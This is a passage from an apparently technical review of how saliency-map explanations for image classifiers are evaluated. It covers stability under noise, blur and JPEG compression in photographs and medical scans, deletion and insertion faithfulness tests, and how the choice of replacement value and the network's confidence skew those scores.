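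Tětková and Hansen measured stability and faithfulness together. They used 391 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and altered their brightness, hue, saturation, angle, size and position. Their stability score is about 1 when a map is as steady as the network's probability for the correct label. They estimated faithfulness by blacking out the highest-ranked pixels and recording how far that probability fell. They tested no CAM methods, but their results show that stability and faithfulness can come apart:

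- Guided Backpropagation, the pixel-level map that Selvaraju and colleagues combined with Grad-CAM, had an average stability of 0.93 but did poorly on faithfulness.
- One version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, had a stability of 0.91 and did well on faithfulness.

The stability scores alone gave no reason to prefer the better method. Tětková and Hansen explain the difference by citing earlier work, which found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the image and depends little on the network. Its map stays stable because the outlines in the image change little.

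Instability doesn't prove that a map is bad either. As with a Grad-CAM map that moves, the network may have switched to other evidence. Instability is more suspicious when the alteration is tiny and the network's output barely changes, because such a switch is then less likely. Even so, two changes in the evidence could cancel out in the score.

### Why a coarse map holds still

Grad-CAM's lead may be due more to its small grid than to the quality of its explanations. For a convolutional network, the suite enlarges a grid of 49 numbers to 224 by 224 pixels, so neighbouring pixels have similar values and their ranks change together. Integrated Gradients calculates a separate value for every pixel and colour channel, 150,528 in all, and each can change independently. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the coarse grid filters out small local changes.

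A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that two pixel-level maps of the same scene share a signal with variance s², and that each has its own random error with variance n² at every pixel. The correlation between them is

r = s² / (s² + n²)

If the error variance is four times the signal variance, r = 1/5 = 0.2, which is about the rank correlation that Integrated Gradients achieved on ImageNet. Averaging both maps over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of one Grad-CAM cell, would divide the error variance by 1,024 and raise the correlation to 0.996 if the signal were constant within each block and the errors were independent. Real errors are correlated between pixels and real signals vary within a block, so the gain would be smaller. But averaging alone could turn one of the least stable maps into one of the most stable without adding any information about the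 network.

Coarseness alone doesn't make a map stable. LIME divides each image into only about 100 patches, yet it was the least stable method overall. It samples at random, so its maps can differ between two runs on the same image. Noise can also shift the patch boundaries, whereas Grad-CAM's grid is fixed.

Stability that comes from a coarse grid is still useful for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a network used the fish or the man needs only a rough location, and a pixel-level map full of changing specks may be harder to read. But a coarse map can't show a change within a cell. If blur makes a network switch from a fish's scales to its fin a few pixels away, the hot spot may not move. A fairer comparison would average every method's map over the same seven-by-seven grid before measuring stability. If Grad-CAM still came first, its lead would reflect how it weighs the evidence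 rather than the size of its cells.

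## Medical images with noise, compression and low contrast

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) took a small step towards such a comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. One of their measures first averages each pixel of a map with its immediate neighbours, although the averaged area is still much smaller than a Grad-CAM cell. Their study also has usable results for JPEG compression and reduced contrast, which the two benchmarks lack.

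They used three collections of medical images, all at 224 by 224 pixels:

- 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions, in seven classes
- 109,309 retinal scans, in four classes
- 5,856 chest X-rays of children, with or without pneumonia

They fine-tuned eight networks on each collection, four convolutional (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and ConvNeXt) and four transformers. All of the networks were 91 to 95 percent accurate on clean test images. They applied eight explanation methods to the convolutional networks, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages pixel-level gradients over several noisy copies of the image. For the transformers, they used two methods designed for that architecture, AttnLRP and LibraGrad.

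### Three ways to compare two maps

The researchers compared the map for each clean image with the map for its corrupted version in three ways. The first is structural similarity, which the stability suite also used. The second is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. The third is their own measure, which they call agreement. To calculate it, they smooth both maps, divide each by its total so that the values add up to 1, and subtract the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them from 1.

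Agreement can be high even when two maps have little in common. The maps for the imaginary fish photograph had a Pearson correlation of only 0.26, but their agreement, calculated without smoothing, was 0.92. Two unrelated maps filled with uniform random numbers would score about 0.85. An agreement of 0.75 can therefore mean a large change.

When two maps disagree completely, their ℓ2 distance is smaller if they have fewer bright pixels. If two pixel-level maps have 50 fully bright pixels each, none in the same place, their distance is √100 = 10. If two class activation maps each have one bright cell of 32 by 32 pixels, again in different places, their distance is √2,048 ≈ 45. SmoothGrad's distances on the corrupted skin images were mostly between 5 and 10, so they are weak evidence for Repetto and colleagues' conclusion that it was the most robust method for convolutional networks.

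For ResNet-50 on skin images, SmoothGrad's structural similarity was 0.62 with reduced contrast and 0.61 with JPEG compression or speckle, even though accuracy fell from 90 to 77 and 73 percent. Like LIME's maps, SmoothGrad's can differ between two runs on the same image, so much of the gap between 0.62 and 1 may come from randomness. Comparing two runs on the clean image would show how much.

### Contrast, compression and speckle

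Structural similarity is the most useful of the three measures for comparing corruptions within one method. The table averages the published results for Grad-CAM over the four convolutional networks. Speckle is grainy noise from the sensor or its electronics.

| | Skin: accuracy | Skin: map similarity | Retina: accuracy | Retina: map similarity | X-ray: accuracy | X-ray: map similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
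| Clean | 91.8% | 1 | 93.5% | 1 | 94.5% | 1 |
| Reduced contrast | 91.3% | 0.83 | 93.3% | 0.89 | 93.0% | 0.84 |
| JPEG | 76.8% | 0.60 | 89.0% | 0.78 | 88.3% | 0.55 |
| Speckle | 73.8% | 0.56 | 86.8% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 0.51 |
| Adversarial noise | label unchanged | 0.44 | label unchanged | 0.53 | label unchanged | 0.43 |

Repetto and colleagues stress that reduced contrast changed the explanations considerably while barely affecting accuracy. This is true of the pixel-level methods: for ResNet-50 on skin images, structural similarity was 0.36 for plain gradient maps and 0.52 for Integrated Gradients. For Grad-CAM it was 0.92, so a doctor might not notice the change.

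With JPEG compression and speckle, the maps and the accuracy usually got worse together. The clearest exception is VGG-16 on compressed X-rays, where accuracy was 96 percent, slightly above its clean result, but the similarity of its Grad-CAM maps fell to 0.64. The researchers compared maps for every test image, including those whose predicted label changed. Speckle must have changed at least a quarter of the labels on the X-rays, so some of the change in the maps reflects a different diagnosis.

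Grad-CAM++ produced steadier maps than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, for every collection and every natural corruption. Both methods use the same coarse grid, so grid size can't explain the difference. Grad-CAM++ may be steadier because it discards negative gradients, which leaves less that can change. Its lead was less consistent on ConvNeXt, where maps from both methods were often the least steady. On compressed skin images, ConvNeXt was the most accurate convolutional network (83 percent) but had the lowest Grad-CAM similarity (0.45). In the wearable-camera study by Zhang and colleagues, however, the weakest network had the least steady maps.

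The best method for transformers depended on the measure. On compressed skin images with a standard vision transformer, AttnLRP had the higher structural similarity (0.76 against 0.42), while LibraGrad had the higher agreement (0.79 against 0.59).

Similarity scores from different papers are hard to compare. *CAMEO* (2026) reports an average structural similarity of 0.758 for Grad-CAM on 3,000 skin images with added noise too faint to see. *CF-CAM* (2025), which promotes a rival method, reports a score of about 0.2 for Grad-CAM on noisy lung images.

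### Noise designed to move the map

For the bottom row of the table, the researchers instead took 100 images per method and computed a perturbation for each that changed the map as much as possible while keeping the network's label. No pixel changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, so the altered image looked the same as the original. On average, these perturbations still changed Grad-CAM maps more than visible speckle or compression did.

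These results are stronger evidence against the maps than the natural ones, although the network's confidence could still change. An ordinary scanner is very unlikely to produce such noise.

A saliency method that is stable under adversarial noise may not be stable under compression. On skin images with the standard vision transformer, AttnLRP had a similarity of 0.95 under adversarial noise but 0.76 under JPEG and 0.72 under speckle. Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 showed the reverse pattern, with a similarity of 0.53 under adversarial noise and 0.78 under both JPEG and speckle. A hospital worried about old, heavily compressed files would therefore learn little from a ranking based on adversarial attacks.

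### Malaria parasites in blood cells

Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added blur to the comparison. They trained four networks (ResNet-18, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer) to decide whether a photograph of a single blood cell shows a malaria parasite. All four were about 96 percent accurate.

The researchers then took images of 100 cells that the networks had classified correctly, half of them infected, and added six levels each of Gaussian noise, blur and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the Grad-CAM maps for the corrupted images with those for the clean ones. The correlation stayed above 0.9 under mild corruption and fell as the corruption got worse. EfficientNet had the lowest correlations overall. In their example for that network, severe Gaussian and salt-and-pepper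 noise moved the hot spot far from its original place, while severe blur moved it much less.

The researchers plot the correlations without giving their values, but they do report EfficientNet's accuracy at the highest level of each corruption: 51 percent for Gaussian noise, 63 percent for salt-and-pepper noise and 83 percent for blur. With two equally common classes, 51 percent is about what random guessing would achieve. A network that is guessing has no good evidence for a map to show, so the large change in the maps under Gaussian noise may accurately reflect the network's failure. A fairer comparison would use corruptions that reduce accuracy by similar amounts, such as salt-and-pepper noise on 20 percent of pixels (74 percent accuracy) and a blur 11 pixels wide (78 percent).

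### Which corruptions matter where

The malaria result seems to reverse the one for photographs.

| Corruption | Grad-CAM maps on photographs | Grad-CAM maps on medical images |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Moved a lot | Moved little on blood cells |
| Gaussian noise | Moved little in a pilot | Moved little on blood cells when mild, a lot when severe |
| JPEG | Moved little in a pilot | Moved somewhat on retinal scans, a lot on skin images and X-rays |
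| Reduced contrast | Barely moved in a pilot | Moved little |

The strength of the corruptions could explain much of this. Kanamugire and Djoumessi's widest blur averages each pixel with neighbours at most 10 pixels away. If we shrink Zhang and colleagues' largest photographs to the same width, their strongest blur has a σ of about 7 pixels and includes neighbours about 20 pixels away. Their pilot may also have used only mild noise, which hardly changed the malaria maps either.

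Kanamugire and Djoumessi suggest another reason. Blur removes fine texture but keeps the parasite's coarse shape, which they think the networks mostly use to locate it. Noise adds false texture everywhere. The layout of the pictures may also matter. A photograph of a man with a fish has a second object that the network can use when the scales disappear, whereas a picture of one blood cell contains little besides the cell. The parasite's small size should make blur more harmful, since blur should hide small things first, but a dark stain may still leave a visible smudge.

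This explanation may not hold for medical images in general. JPEG compression also discards fine detail, and it moved the maps for skin images and X-rays almost as much as speckle did. But it adds artefacts too, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of lost texture.

Training data probably accounts for part of the difference in JPEG results. Photographs from the web are usually compressed already, so a network trained on them has learned from compressed images. The blood cell images came from one institution with standardised staining, and the researchers varied only their position, angle and cropping during training. The choice of network matters too. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, ResNet-18 was still 73 percent accurate, compared with 51 percent for EfficientNet.

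Medical images may also be harder for Grad-CAM than photographs, even without corruption. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues ranked 11 methods on six measures of faithfulness, localisation and stability in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank was 2.67 for ImageNet photographs but 7.78 for CT scans. They suggest diffuse disease, faint borders, reliance on texture and small training sets as causes, but didn't test these separately.

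Studies have not yet established whether noise does the most harm to saliency maps in medical images and blur does the most in photographs. Testing this would require training the same network design on both kinds of image and adjusting each corruption to cause the same loss of accuracy. There is stronger evidence that reduced contrast does little harm to Grad-CAM maps, because this result holds for photographs and for all three medical collections.

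### Accepting or rejecting a finding

No clinicians took part in either study, but the results limit how much a clinician could gain from the check. VGG-16 correctly labeled about 96 of every 100 compressed X-rays, even though its saliency maps had shifted. If a radiologist rejected the 20 labels out of those 100 with the oddest maps, at least 16 of the rejections would be mistakes, because only 4 of the 100 labels were wrong. For malaria, the serious mistake is dismissing a correct finding of infection, which can delay treatment.

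A map that has shifted may also look reasonable. Similarity to the clean map doesn't show whether the new hot spot is on healthy tissue or on another part of the same lesion, and neither study asked doctors to judge. Repetto and colleagues worry about someone using a map to choose where to take a biopsy. The needle could then go to the wrong place even if the diagnosis was right.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi warn that a clinician might see a correct, confident label with a misleading map and have no sign that anything is wrong. Their results are less worrying than this warning, since they found that map stability closely followed the network's confidence. They recommend sending a case for human review when confidence is low or the image is visibly corrupted, instead of relying on the map as a second check.

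A classifier's confidence can be a useful warning that noise is affecting it, but not always. With salt-and-pepper noise on 5 percent of pixels, EfficientNet still classified every cell correctly, but its average confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.87. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, however, the vision transformer was 57 percent accurate with an average confidence of 0.83. The paper defines confidence as the probability of the correct label, but that definition can't apply to this figure. In a two-class task, that probability is at most 0.5 whenever the network is wrong, so the average could not exceed 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.785. The figure is probably the network's confidence in the label it chose, which would mean the network was badly overconfident. Checking the image itself for noise would catch such cases.

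In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) used measures of the network's uncertainty, not saliency maps, to decide whether to accept a label, send it for review or defer to a specialist. They separately tested how stable the maps were, and point out that a map can change a great deal while staying within a lesion.

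A stable saliency map is also no help if it missed the lesion to begin with. In *CAMEO*, more than 40 percent of the total saliency lay along the image border for about half of the 3,000 skin images.

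## Deletion and insertion scores, tested on breast MRI

When a heatmap highlights the border of a skin photograph, the map may be wrong, or the network may be using the border. Comparing the map with the lesion, or with another map, can't show which is true. Deletion and insertion scores are meant to test this by measuring how the network's confidence changes when the image is altered. They are the most common measures of model faithfulness, but their results depend heavily on what replaces the removed parts of the image.

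### Removing an image piece by piece

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the two scores their usual form. They didn't want to judge maps by regions that people had marked, because a network might recognise a car partly by the road under it. A map that highlighted the road would then lose points for being right. Their deletion test works like this:

1. Record the network's probability for the label it predicts.
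2. Turn the highest-ranked pixels black, a fixed number at a time, and record the probability after each step.
3. Continue until the whole image is black.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good, because it means that confidence fell as soon as the top-ranked pixels disappeared. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good. If the test records probabilities p₀ to pₙ at equal steps, the area is

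area = (1/n) · (p₀/2 + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ₋₁ + pₙ/2)

The clean version of the imaginary fish photograph is small enough to work through by hand. The network chooses between "fish" and "dog". Removing a cell means setting its activations to zero. The table gives the probability of "fish" for two rankings of the cells, one from the Grad-CAM map for the "fish" score and the other from a map of the evidence for "fish" over "dog".

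| Cells removed | Map for the "fish" score (body, hands, tail, face) | Map for "fish" over "dog" (body, tail, face, hands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Area | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Removing the hands raises the probability of "fish" back to 0.88, because hands count more towards "dog" than towards "fish". The map for the "fish" score explains that score perfectly but gets the worse deletion result, because the test measures the probability of "fish", which also depends on the "dog" score. A map can therefore get a poor deletion score just because it explains a different output from the one the test measures. Both rankings score 0.94 on insertion from a blank image, because the fish's body alone makes "fish" almost certain.

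RISE is also the name of the method that Petsiuk and colleagues were promoting. It darkens parts of an image with thousands of random masks, then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the network confident. On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, its deletion score was 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. Its insertion score was 0.727, compared with 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The lead in deletion is small and may be partly because RISE and the deletion test both darken pixels to zero.

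### Lost evidence or a strange picture

A photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the network's training data. When the network's confidence falls, the patches may have removed the evidence, or the network may handle such pictures badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. When they trained new networks on pictures altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels still contained enough information to label most photographs, so most of the original drop occurred because the altered pictures were unlike those the first network was trained on.

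Altered pictures can also contain evidence that wasn't there before. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that restoring an oval region on a plain background might lead a network to predict a balloon. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave networks images consisting only of replacement values, and for most kinds of replacement the networks still predicted a class with high confidence. According to Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, such distortions often cause poor maps to score better than good ones.

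This problem affects insertion more than deletion, because insertion starts with an image that has lost nearly everything. Picard and colleagues measured the distance between the network's internal representation of an altered image and that of the nearest training image. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score built up while the altered image was far from the training data, whereas 80 percent of the deletion score built up while it was still fairly close. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for the same reason. It also reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, so the choice of score can favour one style of map.

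### Seven kinds of map for breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much the replacement value matters in a medical task. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and set aside 116 of them for testing. Their classifier was a vision transformer that processes a scan slice by slice. They compared Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and five methods based on attention, the weights that determine how much each patch of an image contributes to the network's representation of the others.

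They removed patches in four ways. The first two replaced them with "black" or "white", values ten standard deviations below or above the average intensity and beyond anything in the test scans. The third used the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, instead blocked the chosen patches inside the transformer so that they contributed nothing to its calculation.

These are the deletion scores for random ranking and four of the methods. Lower is better.

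| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM is only 0.008 better than a random ranking, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead grows to 0.176. Nearly all of this change comes from the random ranking, whose score rises by 0.157 when attention masking replaces black patches, while Grad-CAM's falls by 0.011. Black patches seem to reduce the network's confidence to near chance wherever they are placed, since every ranking in the black column scores close to 0.33, the confidence an uninformed guess would give each of the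 three classes.

With black as the replacement value, the maps perform much like random rankings, probably because "black" was so far outside the normal range. Darkness doesn't explain it, since Grad-CAM leads the random ranking by 0.153 when the replacement is the darkest value in the scan. Grad-CAM also leads by 0.077 with white, so Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that fixed replacement values make the maps perform much like random rankings is true of black but not of white.

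With black patches, the 95 percent intervals for Grad-CAM (0.338 to 0.356) and the random ranking (0.348 to 0.363) overlap, but with attention masking they are far apart. The overlap doesn't prove that the two are equally good, and the intervals are wider than necessary because the researchers averaged the limits of three separate intervals, one per class. Even if a difference of 0.008 is real, it is too small to justify recommending a map.

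The network was only 57 percent accurate, and it missed 47 percent of the malignant cases. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a map can be faithful to a bad network. But a doctor can't use a good deletion score to judge whether the diagnosis is right. The researchers acknowledge that the methods might rank differently on a better network.

The study gives fairly good evidence that the patches Grad-CAM highlighted mattered to this network, and that a test using extreme black patches would not have shown this. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking partly because it separates the methods more clearly. But a wide separation doesn't prove accuracy, and a transformer trained with every patch present may still react oddly when some are missing. Convolutional networks can't use attention masking as it stands, because their filters slide over the whole image and need a value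 at every point.

The researchers also averaged each method's maps across all three labels to make versions that ignore the class. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, the worst of the group and not clearly better than random, so much of its advantage came from explaining a particular label. A map's appearance was a poor guide to its score. In a malignant example, most methods highlighted the lesion but their scores differed. In a scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced quite different maps despite their similar overall scores.

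### Training a new network after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), a solution that requires more computation. They made a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on such images, a large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels contained information that the rest lacked.

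The experiment took a huge amount of computation. It needed 1,350 training runs to cover 18 kinds of map, five levels of removal and three collections of photographs, with five networks for each combination. Plain gradient maps, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients were no better than random at finding informative pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine several noisy maps, did much better. Grad-CAM wasn't tested.

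A deeper problem is that the retrained network isn't the one that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but one of their examples makes the problem look worse than they suggest. They created data with 16 features that all contained noise from the same source, but only four of the features depended on the label. They treated a ranking that put the other 12 first as the worst possible. Removing those 12 quickly lowered accuracy without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy held until the four informative features began to be removed. The researchers count this as a success for ROAR.

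But a linear model can use the 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore probably did rely on those 12, as the ordinary deletion test indicated. ROAR instead measured which features contain information about the label, but a trust check should measure which features the existing model relies on.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that ROAR scores often improved after they processed finished maps in ways that could not add information about the network. They attribute this to a bias toward blurry maps, which could inflate the scores of a coarse method such as Grad-CAM. ROAR also scores a method over a whole collection of images, so a radiologist can't use it to check whether the map for one noisy X-ray is faithful.

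### Looking for a better replacement

Another method, ROAD, needs less computation because it doesn't retrain the model. It fills each removed region with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which looks more natural than a blacked-out region. However, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, point out that the filled region may still contain evidence for the label, and that its shape and position can also reveal the label. Song and colleagues found that ROAD, like ROAR, gives blurry maps better scores.

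Realistic filling can even add evidence. Picard and colleagues return to the classifier that recognises an animal by the snow behind it. If the map correctly ranks the snow first, a program that fills gaps realistically replaces the snow with more snow, and confidence hardly changes. If the program then replaces the animal, it fills that space with snow too. The faithful map gets a bad score because the filling keeps restoring the evidence.

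They also proved that the best map depends on the replacement value even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and sums the results. Turning a pixel black removes wᵢxᵢ from the total, so the best ranking uses both weight and brightness. Adding random noise changes the total by an amount that depends only on wᵢ, so the best ranking uses the weights alone. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 10 and a weight of 1, and another has a brightness of 1 and a weight of 5. Turning the first pixel black removes 10 from the total, while turning the second black removes only 5, so the first is more important. With noise, the second is five times as important as the first. Both rankings are correct because the two tests measure the effects of different changes to the image.

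The researchers tested more than 15 kinds of map on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 photographs, and the deletion ranking changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. None of the 11 existing replacements removed information well while keeping the pictures close to the training data. The researchers propose using an image computed for each network so that the input to its last layer is as close to zero as possible, which gives that network almost no evidence for any class. This image gave a better compromise than the other replacements, but every network needs its own, and the computation may not find the best one.

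Hsieh and colleagues take replacement values from an adversarial copy of the image, in which tiny changes lower the network's accuracy to about chance. Copying a region from this version into the original alters the picture very little. But adversarial pixels push the network away from the label as well as removing evidence for it. A region could therefore score as important because it is easy to attack, even if the network made little use of it in the original image.

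One of the checks in *AIM* is also weaker than it appears. It ranks features at random, compares the damage from removing the top-ranked features first with the damage from removing the bottom-ranked ones first, and treats any gap as bias in the replacement. But a random ranking in reverse is still random, so the average gap is zero for every replacement, even a bad one, and any gap that remains is chance variation. *AIM* also tests whether the two orders of removal rank the explanation methods alike. Its replacement was the most consistent in 5 of 9 image settings, against 4 for a version of ROAD, so the result is not decisive. Its advantage was larger for audio and brain signals.

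### Average drop, and maps made to score well

Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced a simpler measure, average drop, with Grad-CAM++. It dims each pixel according to the map, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright, and compares the confidence pᵢ on the original image with the confidence qᵢ on the dimmed one:

average drop = (100/N) · Σ max(0, pᵢ − qᵢ) / pᵢ

A low percentage is good because it means the highlighted parts were enough to keep the network confident. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) omits this measure and average increase (the share of images on which confidence rises) because a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues identified a flaw in both.

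A map that marks the entire image dims nothing, so it gets the best possible average drop, zero, without explaining anything. Average increase doesn't fully fix this, because a map that leaves out a single pixel might raise confidence slightly on many images, and each of those counts as a full success. Dividing by pᵢ also gives the same loss more weight on images where the network was less confident. A fall of 0.1 is an 11 percent drop from 0.9 but a 50 percent drop from 0.2.

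Once a score becomes standard, researchers can build maps to do well on it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) introduces Ra-NEM, a method that trains a second network to rank pixels so as to directly improve the insertion and deletion areas. During training, the method repeatedly keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest and learns from how much confidence the original network retains.

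On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494 over four networks, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.390 for Grad-CAM++. Ra-NEM came first on three networks but fifth on VGG-16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. In a separate comparison on ResNet-50, Ra-NEM scored 0.607 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.374, but 0.374 is also the average for Integrated Gradients over all four networks, so the gap may be wrong.

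Ra-NEM's high scores are to be expected, because it was trained on the test. Its training used black, blurred and random replacements, and the main score uses black and blurred ones. If the original network reacts oddly to such pictures, the second network can learn to exploit those reactions. Møller and colleagues found that the maps changed when they randomised the original network's weights, and that the maps were the steadiest of the nine methods' under small changes to the image. These checks are useful, but neither rules out such exploitation. The second network also predicts a map for an image without testing that image, and the researchers found cases in which it highlighted the wrong area. It might make more such errors on corrupted photographs, because it was trained only on ordinary ones.

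### When good measures disagree

In the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, methods that did well in one of the three categories (faithfulness, localisation and stability) often did badly in another. The researchers measured localisation with another restoration test, in which they restored the top-ranked regions of a blurred image and recorded how much of the original confidence or accuracy came back. Localisation usually means overlap with an object that people have outlined. Without that comparison, the benchmark has no direct measure of plausibility, and two of its three categories include versions of the same basic experiment.

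Even those experiments gave conflicting results. On ResNet-50, occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, scored a low 0.248 on insertion but a high 0.624 on the restoration test. Insertion and deletion scores also conflicted. On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods, at 0.525, but its deletion score of 0.138 was about twice as bad as the 0.068 of Guided Integrated Gradients, a pixel-level method. This fits the finding in *Making Sense of Dependence* that spread-out maps do better on insertion.

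Part of the conflict would remain even if the tests didn't use strange images. Suppose a photograph shows two identical fish, and the network needs only one whole fish to assign the label. One map highlights the whole left fish, and another highlights the front half of both. Adding the left fish to an empty image produces a confident prediction, but adding the two front halves doesn't. Removing the left fish doesn't change the prediction, because the right one is still there, but removing both front halves leaves no whole fish to detect. Insertion therefore favours the first map and deletion the second. Both scores are correct, because insertion measures whether the highlighted evidence is enough for the label, while deletion measures whether the network can do without it.

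In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) generalise this point by proving that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify what it is supposed to show about the model, and that people should justify their choice of measure by how the explanation will be used. A doctor checking whether a diagnosis depends on a hospital tag needs to know what happens when the tag is removed, so a deletion test fits better. To check whether the highlighted tissue alone supports the diagnosis, the doctor needs something closer to insertion.

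### Low confidence can pass for faithfulness

Corruption adds another difficulty, because it usually lowers the network's confidence before the test removes anything. Suppose that confidence falls in a straight line to 0.05 by the time half of the image is gone, then stays there. If it starts at 0.9 on the clean image, the area is

½ · (0.9 + 0.05)/2 + ½ · 0.05 = 0.26

If confidence starts at 0.4 on the corrupted image, the same calculation gives an area of 0.14. Because a smaller deletion area is better, the corrupted image seems to have the more faithful map, even though both maps located the evidence equally well. Insertion could favor the clean image instead. If confidence rises along the same two paths in reverse, the areas are again 0.26 and 0.14, but a larger insertion area is better.

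Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, measured how strong this effect can be in one pedestrian detector, using 300 pedestrians from each of two collections of driving footage, PIE and JAAD. The study's measure of detection strength combines the detector's confidence with how well the predicted box fits. The correlation between starting detection strength and deletion area was 0.70 on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD. On PIE, the average area was 0.083 for the third of pedestrians with the lowest confidence and 0.200 for the third with the highest. Taken at face value, these results would mean the maps are most faithful when the detector is least confident.

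The obvious correction is to divide the area by the starting confidence, but in the invented example this only reverses the error:

| Way of scoring | Clean image, starting at 0.9 | Corrupted image, starting at 0.4 | Image whose map seems more faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain area | 0.26 | 0.14 | Corrupted |
| Area divided by starting confidence | 0.29 | 0.34 | Clean |
| Curve rescaled to run from 1 down to 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |

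Dividing by the starting confidence exaggerates the final 0.05, which is a larger share of 0.4 than of 0.9. Subtracting the final confidence from the whole curve and then dividing by the total fall gives the right answer here. Hsieh and colleagues rescale accuracy this way. But this correction becomes unreliable when the network starts close to its lowest confidence. If confidence falls from 0.1 to 0.05, a measurement error of 0.01 is a fifth of the total fall, compared with about a hundredth if it falls from 0.9. Florez-Zela found that dividing by the starting strength became unstable in the same circumstances.

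Rescaling also assumes that the two curves would otherwise have the same shape, but softmax often makes their shapes differ. In the imaginary fish photograph, the tail contributes 3 points to the lead of "fish" over "dog" whether or not the picture is blurred. Removing the tail from the clean version lowers the probability of "fish" by only 0.03 percentage points, because "fish" still leads by 8 points, but removing it from the blurred version lowers the probability from 88 to 27 percent. The test would therefore rate the tail as crucial in the blurred picture and irrelevant in the clean one. Tracking the lead instead of the probability would avoid this.

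Another approach is to compare only images with similar starting confidence. Florez-Zela sorted the pedestrians into five bands of detection strength and compared the two collections within each band. In the three middle bands, the areas for PIE were still larger by 0.034 to 0.048, so detection strength didn't explain the whole difference. For corrupted photographs, however, this matching would pair typical blurred pictures with the few clean ones on which the network had unusually low confidence, and those may differ in other ways.

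Scoring a random ranking on every corrupted image would also help. The map and the random ranking would then have the same starting confidence, final confidence and replacement value. The gap between their scores would still depend on how confident the network was, but if the map couldn't beat a random ranking on noisy images, there would be little reason to trust it there.

### Blur inside a blurred image

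Corruption also changes how well a replacement value works. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided blur in their deletion test even for sharp photographs, because a good network can often work out what a small blurred region contains. Møller and colleagues found that blur brings the scores closer together. On one network, Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.466 with black replacement and 0.261 with blur.

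In a photograph that is already blurred, the problem is much worse. Two Gaussian blurs combine like the sides of a right triangle, so adding a blur of σ = 10 to a picture that already has σ = 16 gives

√(16² + 10²) ≈ 18.9

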